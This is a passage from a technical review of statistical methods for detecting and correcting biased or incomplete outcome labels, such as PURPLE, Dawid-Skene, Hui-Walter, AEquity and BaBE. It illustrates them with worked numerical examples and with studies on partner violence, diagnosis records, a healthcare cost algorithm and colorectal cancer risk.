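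| | People | Truly positive | Recorded positive | Recorded chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, mild | 800 | 80 | 64 | 8% |
| Group 1, severe | 200 | 100 | 80 | 40% |
| Group 2, mild | 500 | 50 | 20 | 4% |
| Group 2, severe | 500 | 250 | 100 | 20% |

The true rates are 18% in group 1 and 30% in group 2, but the records show 144 positives in group 1 (14.4%) and 120 in group 2 (12%), so group 1 appears worse affected.

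An analyst sees everything in the table except the truly positive column. In both groups, the recorded chance is five times as high for severe symptoms as for mild ones. If the true chance for mild symptoms is u, the true chance for severe symptoms is therefore 5u. The average true chance is 0.8u + 0.2 × 5u = 1.8u in group 1 and 0.5u + 0.5 × 5u = 3u in group 2. The ratio of group 2's average to group 1's is 3/1.8 = 1.67, which is correct. For the same symptoms, the recorded chance in group 2 is half that in group 1, so group 2's recording rate is also half of group 1's.

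The value of u is still unknown, but it must lie between 0.08 and 0.2. It cannot be higher because 5u is a probability, and it cannot be lower because group 1's recording rate is 0.08/u. The base rate could therefore be anything from 14.4% to 36% in group 1 and from 24% to 60% in group 2. A single outside figure would be enough to determine u. For example, if a survey put group 1's base rate at 18%, u would be 0.1, which would also give the base rate in group 2 and both recording rates.

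In the running example, if people with the same features have the same risk in both groups, PURPLE would estimate that A and B have equal base rates and that B's recording rate is 0.6 times A's. If the analyst also knew that A's records were complete, they could conclude that β in B is 0.4.

The method needs people with similar features in both groups. If everyone in group 1 had mild symptoms and everyone in group 2 had severe ones, the analyst would see recorded chances of 8% and 20% but could not tell how much of the difference came from risk and how much from recording.

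### Tests with known answers

Shanmugam and colleagues first tested PURPLE on simulated data, with 10,000 people in one group and 20,000 in the other. The groups differed in their average features, but the same formula determined everyone's true chance of being positive. In one version, many people had intermediate chances. In the other, they set every chance to 0 or 1 and removed the 40% of the data closest to the boundary, so that the features separated positives from negatives perfectly. Unlike the four methods they compared it with, PURPLE recovered the ratio of base rates in both versions. In the 2021 paper, an older method that relies on some people being certain to be positive performed well on the separated data but worse on the other version.

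They then used records of about 450,000 visits to a Boston-area hospital, with the diagnosis codes from each visit as features. The patients and codes were real, but the researchers simulated a condition that was more likely the more codes a patient had from a chosen list. They hid positives at different rates for Black and white patients. Across four lists of codes, the true ratios of the Black base rate to the white base rate were 0.85, 0.62, 1.08 and 0.95. Some of the older methods gave ratios more than four times too high, and each of them could be too high or too low depending on how many positives were hidden. PURPLE stayed accurate throughout. However, the simulated conditions satisfied all three assumptions by design, so these tests do not show how well the assumptions fit real conditions.

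### Intimate partner violence and hate speech

The main application is to intimate partner violence among women in emergency departments. Shanmugam and colleagues used 293,297 visits to the Boston hospital and 15.4 million visits from a national US sample. A visit counted as a recorded positive if it had a diagnosis code for abuse, and the other codes served as features. The table shows the estimated base rate in each group divided by the base rate among all other patients. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random splits of the data, so they exclude error from false assumptions.

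| Group | National sample | Boston hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 2.44 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.31 |
| Medicare (public insurance mainly for people over 65) | 0.37 ± 0.01 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Not legally married | no data | 1.48 ± 0.21 |
| Poorest quarter of zip codes | 1.16 ± 0.02 | no data |
| Richest quarter of zip codes | 0.87 ± 0.03 | no data |
| Central counties of the largest cities | 1.18 ± 0.02 | no data |

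In the national sample, the estimated base rate for white patients was 0.82 times that for non-white patients, but the order of the racial groups differed somewhat between the two datasets. The ratio for unmarried patients was about 2 in the 2021 paper, which used a smaller sample of women admitted to hospital.

The correction makes the most difference for income. Recorded diagnoses show no consistent trend across income groups, but the corrected base rate falls as income rises. This suggests that hospitals record a smaller share of the cases among poorer women. Earlier research also found that the rate falls with income, and this agreement is the main outside support for the estimates, since nobody knows the true ratios.

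The insurance results are less secure than their small standard deviations suggest. The Boston insurance data cover only Medicaid and Medicare patients, so the two Boston figures express the same comparison in opposite directions (1/0.38 is about 2.6). Medicare patients are also much older on average, and Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of partner violence given the same symptoms depends on age. A head injury, for example, may be more likely to come from a fall at age 80 than at 30.

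Shanmugam and Pierson also applied PURPLE to 448,000 comments on news websites. The recorded label was whether most annotators called a comment toxic, and the groups were the identities the comments referred to. The estimated rates of toxicity were highest for comments about transgender, Black, Muslim or homosexual people. In a test that treated the annotators' labels as true and hid some of them, the remaining labels made toxicity look more than twice as common in comments about Black people as in comments about white people. PURPLE correctly estimated a smaller difference.

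The assumptions are harder to defend for comments than for injuries. Annotators may call a harmless comment toxic, which would be a false positive. The features summarize the text numerically and probably reveal the identity mentioned, so few comments about different groups may be similar enough to compare.

### When equal symptoms do not mean equal risk

The third assumption fails if the same symptoms carry a different risk in each group. Suppose the risk for the same symptoms in group 2 is 1.5 times that in group 1, so group 2's true chances are 0.15 and 0.75. Its base rate is then 45%, and the true ratio is 45/18 = 2.5. PURPLE still estimates 1.67, because it attributes the extra recorded cases to better recording in group 2. In general, if the risk for the same symptoms differs by a constant factor, the estimate equals the true ratio divided by that factor.

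Shanmugam and colleagues argue that the factor will usually favour the group with the higher base rate. For example, if a man and a woman come to hospital with the same injuries, partner violence is more likely to have caused the woman's. They prove that when the factor does favour that group, the estimate is a lower bound on the true ratio. They conclude that any group PURPLE's estimates show to be disproportionately affected is in fact disproportionately affected.

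The lower bound is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Suppose the same symptoms carry half as much risk in group 2 as in group 1. Group 2's base rate is then 15%, below group 1's 18%, so group 1 has both the higher base rate and the higher risk for the same symptoms, as the proof requires. The true ratio of group 1 to group 2 is 1.2. PURPLE estimates 0.6, which is lower than the true ratio but suggests that group 2 is worse affected. The bound is safe to use only if the analyst already knows which group has the higher base rate.

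It is more useful to ask how large a difference in risk would reverse a finding. An estimated ratio of 1.67 identifies the right group as long as the same symptoms carry more than 1/1.67, or 60%, as much risk in that group as in the other. The national Medicaid finding would reverse only if the same codes carried less than 41% as much risk for Medicaid patients as for others. The finding for the poorest zip codes would reverse below 86%, which is a much smaller difference.

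### What the two model checks can detect

Shanmugam and colleagues propose two checks on the assumptions. The first compares PURPLE's predictions of the recorded labels with those of a model in which symptoms can have different effects in each group. If the more flexible model predicts better, at least one assumption is false. The second checks whether PURPLE is calibrated within each group. Among people to whom it gives a 10% chance of a recorded diagnosis, about 10% should have one.

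Both checks use recorded labels, so they detect only failures that the formula c_g p(x) cannot reproduce. The table uses groups 1 and 2 again and changes one assumption at a time. Each ratio is group 2's base rate divided by group 1's.

| Situation | True ratio | PURPLE's estimate | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.67 | 1.67 | Nothing to detect |
| The same symptoms carry 1.5 times the risk in group 2 | 2.50 | 1.67 | No |
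| The same symptoms carry half the risk in group 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 | No |
| Records capture mild cases half as often as severe ones in both groups | 1.67 | 1.96 | No |
| Records capture mild cases half as often as severe ones in group 2 only | 1.67 | Between 1.67 and 1.96 | Yes, with enough data |

In the last row, the recorded chance for severe symptoms is 5 times that for mild ones in group 1 but 10 times in group 2, so no shared p(x) can fit both groups. In the row above, the ratio is 10 in both groups, so the formula fits perfectly with the wrong p(x).

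The partner violence estimates passed both checks. According to the 2021 paper, however, its calibration results were imprecise because few visits have a code for abuse.

### Evidence on whether recording is random

The second assumption, that recording is random within each group, can be tested directly where researchers have measured a condition in everyone. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used blood samples that UK Biobank, a large British health study, took from all its participants at enrolment. Among 186,449 people, 19% of those with blood values in the range for diabetes had no diagnosis or treatment on record, as did 32% of those in the range for chronic kidney disease and 62% of those in the range for anaemia. A single blood test does not establish a diagnosis, and doctors may have decided that some borderline values did not need one.

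The chance that a condition was recorded varied widely between patients. Jeong and colleagues used people's earlier records to predict how likely each person with a diabetes-range value was to have a diagnosis. In the tenth with the lowest predictions, 20% had one, compared with 98% in the highest tenth. Diagnosis itself may explain part of this difference, since people with diagnosed diabetes see doctors more often. But severity also mattered among people whose anaemia was not yet on record. Within five years, doctors had recorded the anaemia for 23% of those just below the normal range and 54% of those furthest below. This resembles the undetectable case in the table, where the records capture severe cases more often in both groups. In simulations by Shanmugam and colleagues, recording rates that varied with one feature caused only small errors, but the size of the error depends on how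 strongly the rates vary and how much the groups differ.

The blood tests also allowed a direct comparison of recording rates. Among participants with anaemia-range values, 57% of non-white people had a record of anaemia, compared with 36% of white people. The rate was 45% in the most deprived fifth and 34% in the least deprived. An analyst who made the usual assumption that more cases go unrecorded in disadvantaged groups would have corrected in the wrong direction.

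Some methods allow the recording rate to depend on features. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) reports one that did almost as well in experiments as a method that used the true recording rates. But Jeong and colleagues point out that such methods must restrict how the rate depends on the features.

### Outcomes known only for people who had a test

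Some datasets also show who had a test, which helps to separate unrecorded positives from true negatives. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) describes how developers often label untested patients as negative. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, the less-tested group's labels miss more positives. The recording rate would equal the share of the group that had a test if the tests were accurate and doctors chose at random whom to test within each group, but doctors tend to test people who seem ill.

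Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, assume that tests are accurate and that tested and untested people with the same features have the same risk. Like PURPLE, their method also assumes that group membership does not affect risk once the features are known. It works as follows:

1. Train a risk model on the tested people only.
2. Train a second model to predict each person's chance of having a test from their features and group.
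3. Keep the test results as labels, and give each untested person the risk model's estimate as a provisional label.
4. Retrain the risk model on everyone, with an extra term in the loss that lowers the estimates for untested people, most of all for those who were likely to have had a test.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The extra term counteracts a bias in recorded labels, which tend to exaggerate the relative risk of groups that doctors test more often. It has no effect on people with no chance of being tested, because the data contain nobody comparable to learn from. In simulations and on hospital sepsis data with simulated testing decisions, the method reduced the difference in performance between groups without lowering the model's overall accuracy.

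The assumption about tested and untested people fails if doctors act on something missing from the data, such as how much pain a patient is in. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2023) includes such hidden factors in a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each unknown. In the model, risk depends on the recorded features and a hidden factor, and the chance of a test depends on risk and on other influences such as screening policy. Many combinations of these would fit the data, so the model includes two constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the base rate in the whole population at a known figure. The expertise constraint states that certain features affect testing only through risk. For example, among people with the same cancer risk, height might not affect whether a doctor orders a test.

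In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint brought the estimates closer to the truth and narrowed their ranges, with one exception: the expertise constraint did not improve the accuracy of the estimate of how much the hidden factor varied. The researchers then applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 younger women from UK Biobank. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those had a cancer diagnosis. National statistics put the overall rate at 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. Without the national rate, the model estimated that risk first rises and then falls with age, contrary to medical evidence, because it generalised from the few women who have mammograms before the usual screening age, who are at unusually high risk, to everyone of their age.

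Outcomes for untested women are mostly unknown, but some returned for a later visit. Among these, 4.1% of women in the highest fifth of predicted risk were diagnosed in the later period, compared with 1.6% in the lowest fifth. The model also estimates how often doctors test one group compared with another at the same level of risk. Its estimates suggested that Black and Asian women had fewer mammograms than their risk would warrant, but these groups were small and the uncertainty ranges included the possibility of no difference.

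Chronic kidney disease has a similar problem, since both testing and diagnosis are uneven. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) treats a patient's true state as a hidden variable that changes over time. According to Jeong and colleagues, the paper used this model to correct the bias in a risk score without any measurements of kidney function.

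Other models combine biased reports with a more trustworthy source. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses residents' reports of city problems and government inspection ratings, and estimates how the reporting rate varies with an area's population. The combined model's predictions correlated at 0.53 with the true ratings, compared with 0.10 for a model trained on reports alone. The reports-only model was better at predicting further reports, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24, because it had also learned which areas tend to report problems.

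## Estimating the distortion from outside evidence

An analyst who has only the recorded labels must rely on assumptions to estimate the errors in them. Evidence from outside the records can replace some of these assumptions. This evidence can come from experts who check a few hundred cases, several people who label the same case, a better measure of the outcome, or studies that measured the same kind of error elsewhere.

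### Counting errors in a gold-standard sample

*Gold-standard labels* are a small set of labels made carefully enough that researchers treat them as true. They may come from an expert panel in medicine, or from professional fact-checkers, whose verdicts researchers use to judge those of crowd workers.

If the gold-standard cases also have recorded labels, the analyst can estimate the error rates by counting how often the two disagree. Experts label a random sample from each group to provide the gold standard. A sample of 100 people from group B would contain about 30 true positives, and the records would miss about 12 of them, so β = 12/30 = 0.4.

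Such an estimate is imprecise because only the 30 true positives provide information about β. Its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/30), or about 0.09, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.58. B's 180 recorded positives could therefore correspond to anywhere from about 230 to 420 true ones. Halving the interval requires four times as many gold-standard labels.

The experts can also be wrong. Walter and Irwig warn that assuming a senior clinician always diagnoses correctly biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Hui and Walter (1980) explain in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that if the standard test misses some people with the disease, a new test that detects them appears to give false positives. Similarly, the estimate of α is too high if an expert panel misses true positives that the records identify, and the estimate of β is too low if the panel and the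 records miss the same people.

### Judging people on cases they never saw

Often the experts have labelled one set of cases and the person whose bias is in question has judged another. A hospital may have a panel's verdicts on a few hundred patients, none of whom a particular doctor has ever treated. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *using machine bias to measure human bias*, propose a way to connect the two sets. It measures bias as the difference between groups in a person's true positive rate, which is 1 − β for the labels that person produces. The steps are:

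1. For each decision-maker, train a model to predict that person's past decisions from the features. The model learns the person's biases along with everything else.
2. Adjust the model's cut-off in each group until the number of people it marks as positive is a fixed multiple, c, of the number the person marked as positive. The same c applies to every group and every decision-maker.
3. Apply the model to the gold-standard cases, to predict what the person would have decided.
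4. Compare these predictions with the gold-standard labels. Calculate the true positive rate in each group, subtract one from the other, and divide by c.

The adjustment in step 2 removes bias that comes from training the model rather than from the person. Suppose one doctor made all the diagnoses in the running example and missed 40% of B's positives at random, and the features separate true positives from true negatives well. Each true positive in B then has about a 60% chance of being recorded as positive. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the model would mark all 300 as positive, and the doctor would appear unbiased. With c = 1, the cut-off rises until the model marks only 180 people in B, as the doctor did. The model then finds 60% of the true positives in B and 100% in A, which matches the doctor's gap of 40 percentage points.

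Dong and colleagues prove that the estimate is exact if the model has the correct form for the person's decisions. Their proof depends on two conditions. Once we know the person's decision, the true label must give no further information about the model's prediction. Once we know the model's prediction, the true label must give no further information about the person's decision. In each group, it then follows that

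Pr(model says positive | truly positive) / Pr(person says positive | truly positive) = c.

The condition on the person's decision fails if the person knows something relevant that the features leave out. In the version of group A with less informative features, 400 people have a 60% true chance of being positive, 600 have a 10% chance, and every label is correct. A doctor who examines the patients could label all 1,000 correctly, but a model of that doctor has only the features. With c = 1, the model marks 300 of the 400 higher-risk people as positive, and 180 of them are truly positive. The method would estimate the doctor's true positive rate as 180/300 = 60%, when it is 100%. If the features were equally uninformative in the other group, the two errors would cancel. If they were highly informative there, the estimated gap between the groups would be up to 40 points, even though the doctor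 is unbiased.

The experiments did not test this situation. Dong and colleagues took the real features from four public datasets on income, credit default, promotion and hospital readmission, but simulated both the true labels and the decisions of ten people. Each simulated person found about 95% of the truly positive men but a smaller share of the truly positive women. In one version, the simulated people ranked women correctly but set too high a bar for them, and found between 54% and 90% of the truly positive women. In another, they also misused a feature, such as education, so they ranked women wrongly and found between 50% and 90%. The researchers used different types of model to create the true labels and to imitate the people, so that the condition for the guarantee would not hold exactly. However, the simulated people had no information beyond the features.

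The method had three competitors:

- The difference in selection rates compares the share of each group that the person marks as positive.
- A model trained only on the gold-standard labels predicts the true labels of the cases the person judged.
- Confident learning estimates the true labels from all the labels combined.

The table shows the average error in the estimated gap when 30% of people were truly positive and the simulated people set too high a bar for women.

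| Dataset | Gold-standard labels per group | Dong and colleagues | Selection rates | Gold-standard labels only | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.231 |
| Income | 400 | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 0.231 |
| Credit | 100 | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.116 | 0.234 |
| Credit | 400 | 0.073 | 0.216 | 0.107 | 0.238 |
| Promotion | 100 | 0.072 | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.229 |
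| Promotion | 400 | 0.049 | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.228 |
| Readmission | 100 | 0.078 | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.252 |
| Readmission | 400 | 0.029 | 0.133 | 0.103 | 0.252 |

The true gaps averaged about 0.23, so an analyst who always reported no bias would have been wrong by 0.23 on average. Confident learning did no better, but the researchers ran it on both groups together, and separate thresholds for men and women might have improved it. The comparison with selection rates is also somewhat unfair, because they are on a different scale. In the running example, selection rates differ by 12 points (30% against 18%), while true positive rates differ by 40 points.

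With 100 gold-standard labels per group, the new method's error was still at least about a third of the average gap. This is accurate enough to identify a severely biased person, but not to rank neighbouring simulated people, whose true gaps differed by only 0.04. The method had no clear advantage in some settings. On the credit data with 20% positives and 100 gold-standard labels per group, its error was 0.129, compared with 0.115 for the model trained on gold-standard labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out step 2 mattered most on the same data, where it raised the error from 0.089 to 0.161 with 400 labels per group. It made almost no difference on the readmission data with 30% positives.

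### Comparing several imperfect labels

Even when nobody's labels can be treated as correct, comparing several people's labels for the same cases may show how often each person is wrong. *Latent-class models* treat the true label as a hidden category and estimate it from the pattern of agreement. They assume that the labellers' errors are independent given the true label.

Suppose two reviewers read the files of all 1,000 people in group B and never mark a true negative as positive. Each marks 180 people as positive, and 108 people are on both lists. Reviewer 1 found 108 of reviewer 2's 180 positives, or 60%. If their errors are independent, reviewer 1 also found about 60% of all the true positives. The analyst can then estimate that there are 180/0.6 = 300 true positives and that each reviewer missed 40% of them, so β is 0.4 for both.

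If reviewers can also mark true negatives as positive, the chance that both mark a person as positive is

π(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − π)α₁α₂,

where π is the base rate and the subscripts identify the reviewers. Similar formulas apply to the other combinations of labels. Two reviewers are again too few, with five unknowns and three independent figures. A third makes it seven of each.

Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate labellers' error rates with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the true labels and calculating the error rates:

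1. Guess each case's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the base rate and each labeller's error rates.
3. Use these rates to calculate each case's probability of being truly positive. Labels from more accurate people now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results settle.

An analyst looking for label bias would estimate a labeller's error rates separately for groups A and B, so that the rates can differ between them.

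Hui and Walter show that a second population can take the place of a third labeller. They assume that each of two tests has the same error rates in both populations and that the populations have different base rates. This leaves six unknowns to estimate from six independent figures. Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium.

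| | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Mantoux positive, Tine negative | 4 | 31 |
| Mantoux negative, Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

Hui and Walter used these eight counts to estimate base rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. They estimated missed-positive rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test, and false-record rates of 0.7% and 1.6%, respectively. The sanatorium study also included 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test missed 3.3%, which agrees well with the estimated missed-positive rates, even though Hui and Walter did not use the culture results to make their estimates.

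To measure label bias against group B, an analyst would need two populations within B, such as patients at two clinics with different base rates, and two such populations within A. Hui and Walter suggest comparing men with women, or one age group with another, but this assumes that the tests are equally accurate for both groups and so rules out the bias the analyst wants to measure.

#### When all the labellers share a bias

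Independent errors are most plausible when labels come from unrelated sources, such as an X-ray and a blood test, the example Hui and Walter give. Reviewers who read the same files can miss the same people. Suppose that 100 of B's 300 true positives seldom see a doctor and have nothing in their files that points to the condition. Each reviewer finds 90% of the other 200, or 180 people, and 162 people are on both lists. The calculation gives each reviewer a detection rate of 162/180 = 90% and a total of 200 true positives, so the estimate of β is 0.1 instead of the true 0.4.

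More reviewers of the same kind would not help. A third reviewer would also find 180 people, and about 146 would be on all three lists, which is the number expected if there were 200 true positives. The model fits the data perfectly, so no test of its fit can reveal the problem.

Shared errors can make a more accurate source look unreliable. Suppose two reviewers rely on the same files and mark the same 180 people, while a third examines everyone in person and correctly marks all 300 true positives. A latent-class model fits these labels by treating only the 180 as positive and the first two reviewers as perfect. The third reviewer then appears to have wrongly marked 120 of the 820 people the model treats as negative, a false-record rate of 15%.

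Dong and colleagues raise the same objection to pooling people's judgements. If everyone whose decisions are under review shares a stereotype, combining their labels reproduces it. They prefer a panel that works under conditions designed to reduce bias, with more time, more expertise or better deliberation. But extra time does not help if the file lacks the relevant facts.

### Checking a proxy against a better measure

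Some proxies can be compared with a measure closer to the outcome of interest. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known example. It audits a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as additional appointments and dedicated nurses. The algorithm is meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicts medical costs. Such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates.

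The researchers obtained the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They linked the scores to later costs and to medical records, which included diagnoses, laboratory results and measurements such as blood pressure. They then compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should be equally ill on average if the score measures need equally well in both groups.

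The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for a programme that provided extra help. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues trace the bias to unequal access to care, which means that less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs.

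Black patients had higher average costs than White patients ($8,442 a year compared with $7,540), so average costs alone would not have revealed the problem. But their costs were only 12% higher, while their average number of active chronic conditions was 58% higher (1.9 compared with 1.2). Costs therefore greatly understated the difference in illness.

To turn such a comparison into error rates, an analyst must choose a threshold for each measure and treat the better measure as the truth. β is then the share of high-need patients whose costs are not high, calculated separately for each group. Guerdan and colleagues did this with chronic conditions when they compared enrolled and unenrolled patients.

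The better measure may still have the same bias in a milder form, because a chronic condition is in the records only if somebody diagnosed it. Black patients in the audit had fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, despite being more ill. If this made their conditions more likely to go undiagnosed, the real difference in health was larger than the audit found. The laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, and several also showed worse health among Black patients. For example, average HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 6.4% in Black patients and 5.9% in White patients. But these results also exist only for people who were tested.

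### Choosing an outcome from a small sample

An organisation may have several outcomes it could predict and no agreement on which is best. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, developed AEquity to help with this choice before anyone trains the final model. It measures whether people with the same label are equally varied in each group. The idea is that if a "high-risk" label means the same thing for Black and White patients, a model should find high-risk patients in both groups about equally hard to learn.

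AEquity uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. The procedure is:

1. Take a small sample with equal numbers from each group, and label it with every candidate outcome.
2. For each outcome, train the autoencoder on the patients in one group who share a label, using progressively larger samples.
3. Plot the reconstruction error against the sample size, and use the curvature to estimate how much data the network needs. The score is the base-2 logarithm of this estimate, so a higher score means that the patients are harder to learn.
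4. Compare the groups' scores, and choose the outcome with the smallest difference.

Gulamali and colleagues applied this method to the data from the health-cost audit. A sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the total, was enough to distinguish the outcomes. Among high-risk patients, the scores of Black and White patients differed by 0.47 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.52) when total cost was the outcome. On this scale, 0.47 means one group needs about 39% more data than the other. When the outcome was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (−0.04 to 0.16). The method therefore favoured the outcome that the original audit had also found fairer.

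This agreement is encouraging, but AEquity does not measure label error directly. In the running example, suppose the 180 recorded positives in B are a random selection of B's 300 true positives, and so have the same mixture of features. If A's positives have a similar mixture, the two groups will have equal high-risk scores, although β is 0.4 in B and 0 in A. B's 120 missed positives would be among its recorded negatives and might make those harder to learn, but real variety within the group could have the same effect. In the cost data, low-risk Black and White patients had significantly different scores for all three outcomes, including chronic conditions. Gulamali and colleagues suggest that this may reflect real differences in complexity or problems with the sample.

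A second application shows how difficult the scores are to interpret. In a national health survey, the researchers compared death within one year with death within five years. The difference between Black and White participants was 1.00 for one year and 0.60 for five, so they chose five. But death within five years is a different outcome, not a more accurate record of death within one year, so the smaller difference does not show that the one-year labels contain errors.

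AEquity also cannot supply a correct outcome if all the candidate outcomes are poor. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that gold-standard labels may still be necessary when AEquity detects a systematic distortion. They did not look for label bias in their chest X-ray data because it had no gold-standard labels beyond those already in the dataset.

### Using error rates from another source or population

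An analyst can sometimes see the distortion by comparing official records with a survey of the same population, using the survey as the base-rate anchor. With α = 0, a survey rate of 30% for group B again gives a β of 0.4. But the survey has to be equally reliable in every group, and people may hide a condition from an interviewer as well as from a doctor. If a sixth of B's true positives hid it from the interviewer, the survey rate would be 25% and the estimate of β would fall to 0.28. The blood tests that Jeong and colleagues compared with diagnoses avoid this problem because they do not depend on anyone's answers.

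When no survey covers the population, the error rates may come from a study of a different one. Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi (2024) develop a method for this in *BaBE* (Bayesian Bias Elimination). They assume that researchers have measured both the true value and its biased record in one population. They use these data to learn how the record depends on the true value in each group, then apply that relationship to a population where only the record is available.

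With yes-or-no labels, this means carrying over α and β for each group. The base rate in the new population is then

(recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β).

Suppose researchers in one town have found that α is 0 and β is 0.4 for group B. In a second town, the records mark 120 of 1,000 people in group B as positive. If the error rates are the same in both towns, 120/0.6 = 200 of those 1,000 people are truly positive.

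The share of recorded negatives that are truly positive can differ between towns even when the records have the same error rate, so an analyst can't safely carry that share over from one town to another. In the first town, 120 of B's 820 recorded negatives are truly positive, or 15%. In the second, 80 of 880 are, or 9%. Applying the 15% figure to the second town would overestimate the number of missed positives. A standard model trained in the first town to predict true labels from recorded ones would produce the same overestimate.

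BaBE extends the calculation to scores with many possible values. It starts with the assumption that, within each group, every true value is equally common. It then uses the known error pattern to calculate how likely each true value is given each observed score, updates the estimate of how common each true value is, and repeats these two steps until the estimate settles. This is another use of the EM algorithm. The method also gives the probability of each possible true value for an individual, which the analyst can use to assign a corrected label.

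Binkyte and colleagues tested the transfer on synthetic data. They simulated 30,000 people with a true skill between 0 and 99 and an observed score that was about 20% too low in one group and 2% too high in the other. True skill was centred on 40 in the disadvantaged group and 80 in the advantaged one. They learned the error pattern from these data and applied it to three new populations, where the disadvantaged group's average was 40, 60 or 80. BaBE recovered the distribution of true skill well in all three. A decision tree trained on the original population was nearly as accurate as BaBE at selecting skilled people when the average stayed at 40, but less accurate when it changed. The groups' true positive rates differed by almost the maximum possible amount when decisions followed the observed scores, but by close to zero with BaBE.

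The synthetic populations were designed to have identical error patterns, but real populations may not. Recording depends on doctors, insurance rules and police practices, which vary between places. The direction of the bias can also change. Costs understated the needs of Black patients in the American audit, but Jeong and colleagues found that British records of anaemia were more complete for non-white people than for white people. Before applying one population's error rates to another, an analyst therefore needs some evidence that the two have similar recording practices, such as a small gold-standard sample from the new population.

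### Using a trusted outcome to expose a distorted input

A label in one dataset is often a feature in another. For example, a past diagnosis may help predict a future illness. If the later outcome is measured reliably, an analyst can compare how well the feature predicts it in each group. A feature that predicts the outcome in one group but not in another may be less accurate in the second.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, applied this idea to family history of colorectal cancer. They followed 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, none of whom had the disease at the start. The outcome was colorectal cancer within ten years, which they identified from follow-up surveys, cancer registries and death records.

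| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 53,805 | 24,031 |
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported family history, relative to those without | 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29) | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.38) |

Black participants reported less family history even though they had more cancer. After adjusting for age (last row), a reported history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among White participants but no increase among Black participants. Zink and colleagues conclude that worse recording of family history among Black participants contributes to this difference.

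They then compared two models that used the same medical and lifestyle features. The race-blind model applied one rule to everyone, while the race-adjusted model allowed both the overall risk and the effect of family history to differ by race. In the race-blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26. In the race-adjusted model, it multiplied the odds by 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among participants without a reported history, the race-adjusted model gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of White participants. One reason is that "no family history" is less reassuring when the information is unreliable, although differences in screening and access to care probably contribute too.

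The adjustment changed who would be a priority for screening more than it changed accuracy. Black participants made up 69.1% of the whole sample. They made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model, which had underestimated their risk, and 74.4% under the adjusted model. The AUC rose only from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 among White participants.

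The comparison shows that the recorded feature carries less information in one group, but not which errors are responsible. Random omissions alone would have little effect. Suppose a true family history multiplies the risk by 1.74 in both groups, and the records miss half of the Black participants who have one, leaving 5.9% of Black participants with an unrecorded history. Those with a recorded history would still have 1.74 times the risk of those who truly have none. The missed cases would raise the average risk among Black participants with no recorded history by only about 5%, so the observed ratio would still be about 1.66. Other explanations are needed for the actual ratio of 0.98, such as false reports, omissions concentrated among those at highest risk, or a real difference in what family history predicts. Zink and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped the "don't know"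 answers differently, added social and economic features, and changed the definition of the outcome, but these checks do not yield a value for β.

The approach also requires the outcome to be recorded equally well in both groups. If cancers among Black participants had gone undiagnosed more often, the adjusted model would have predicted a lower risk for them and given them lower priority for screening. Zink and colleagues warn that race adjustment may not improve predictions when the label is biased.

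## Assuming the true labels are fair and reweighting the data to match

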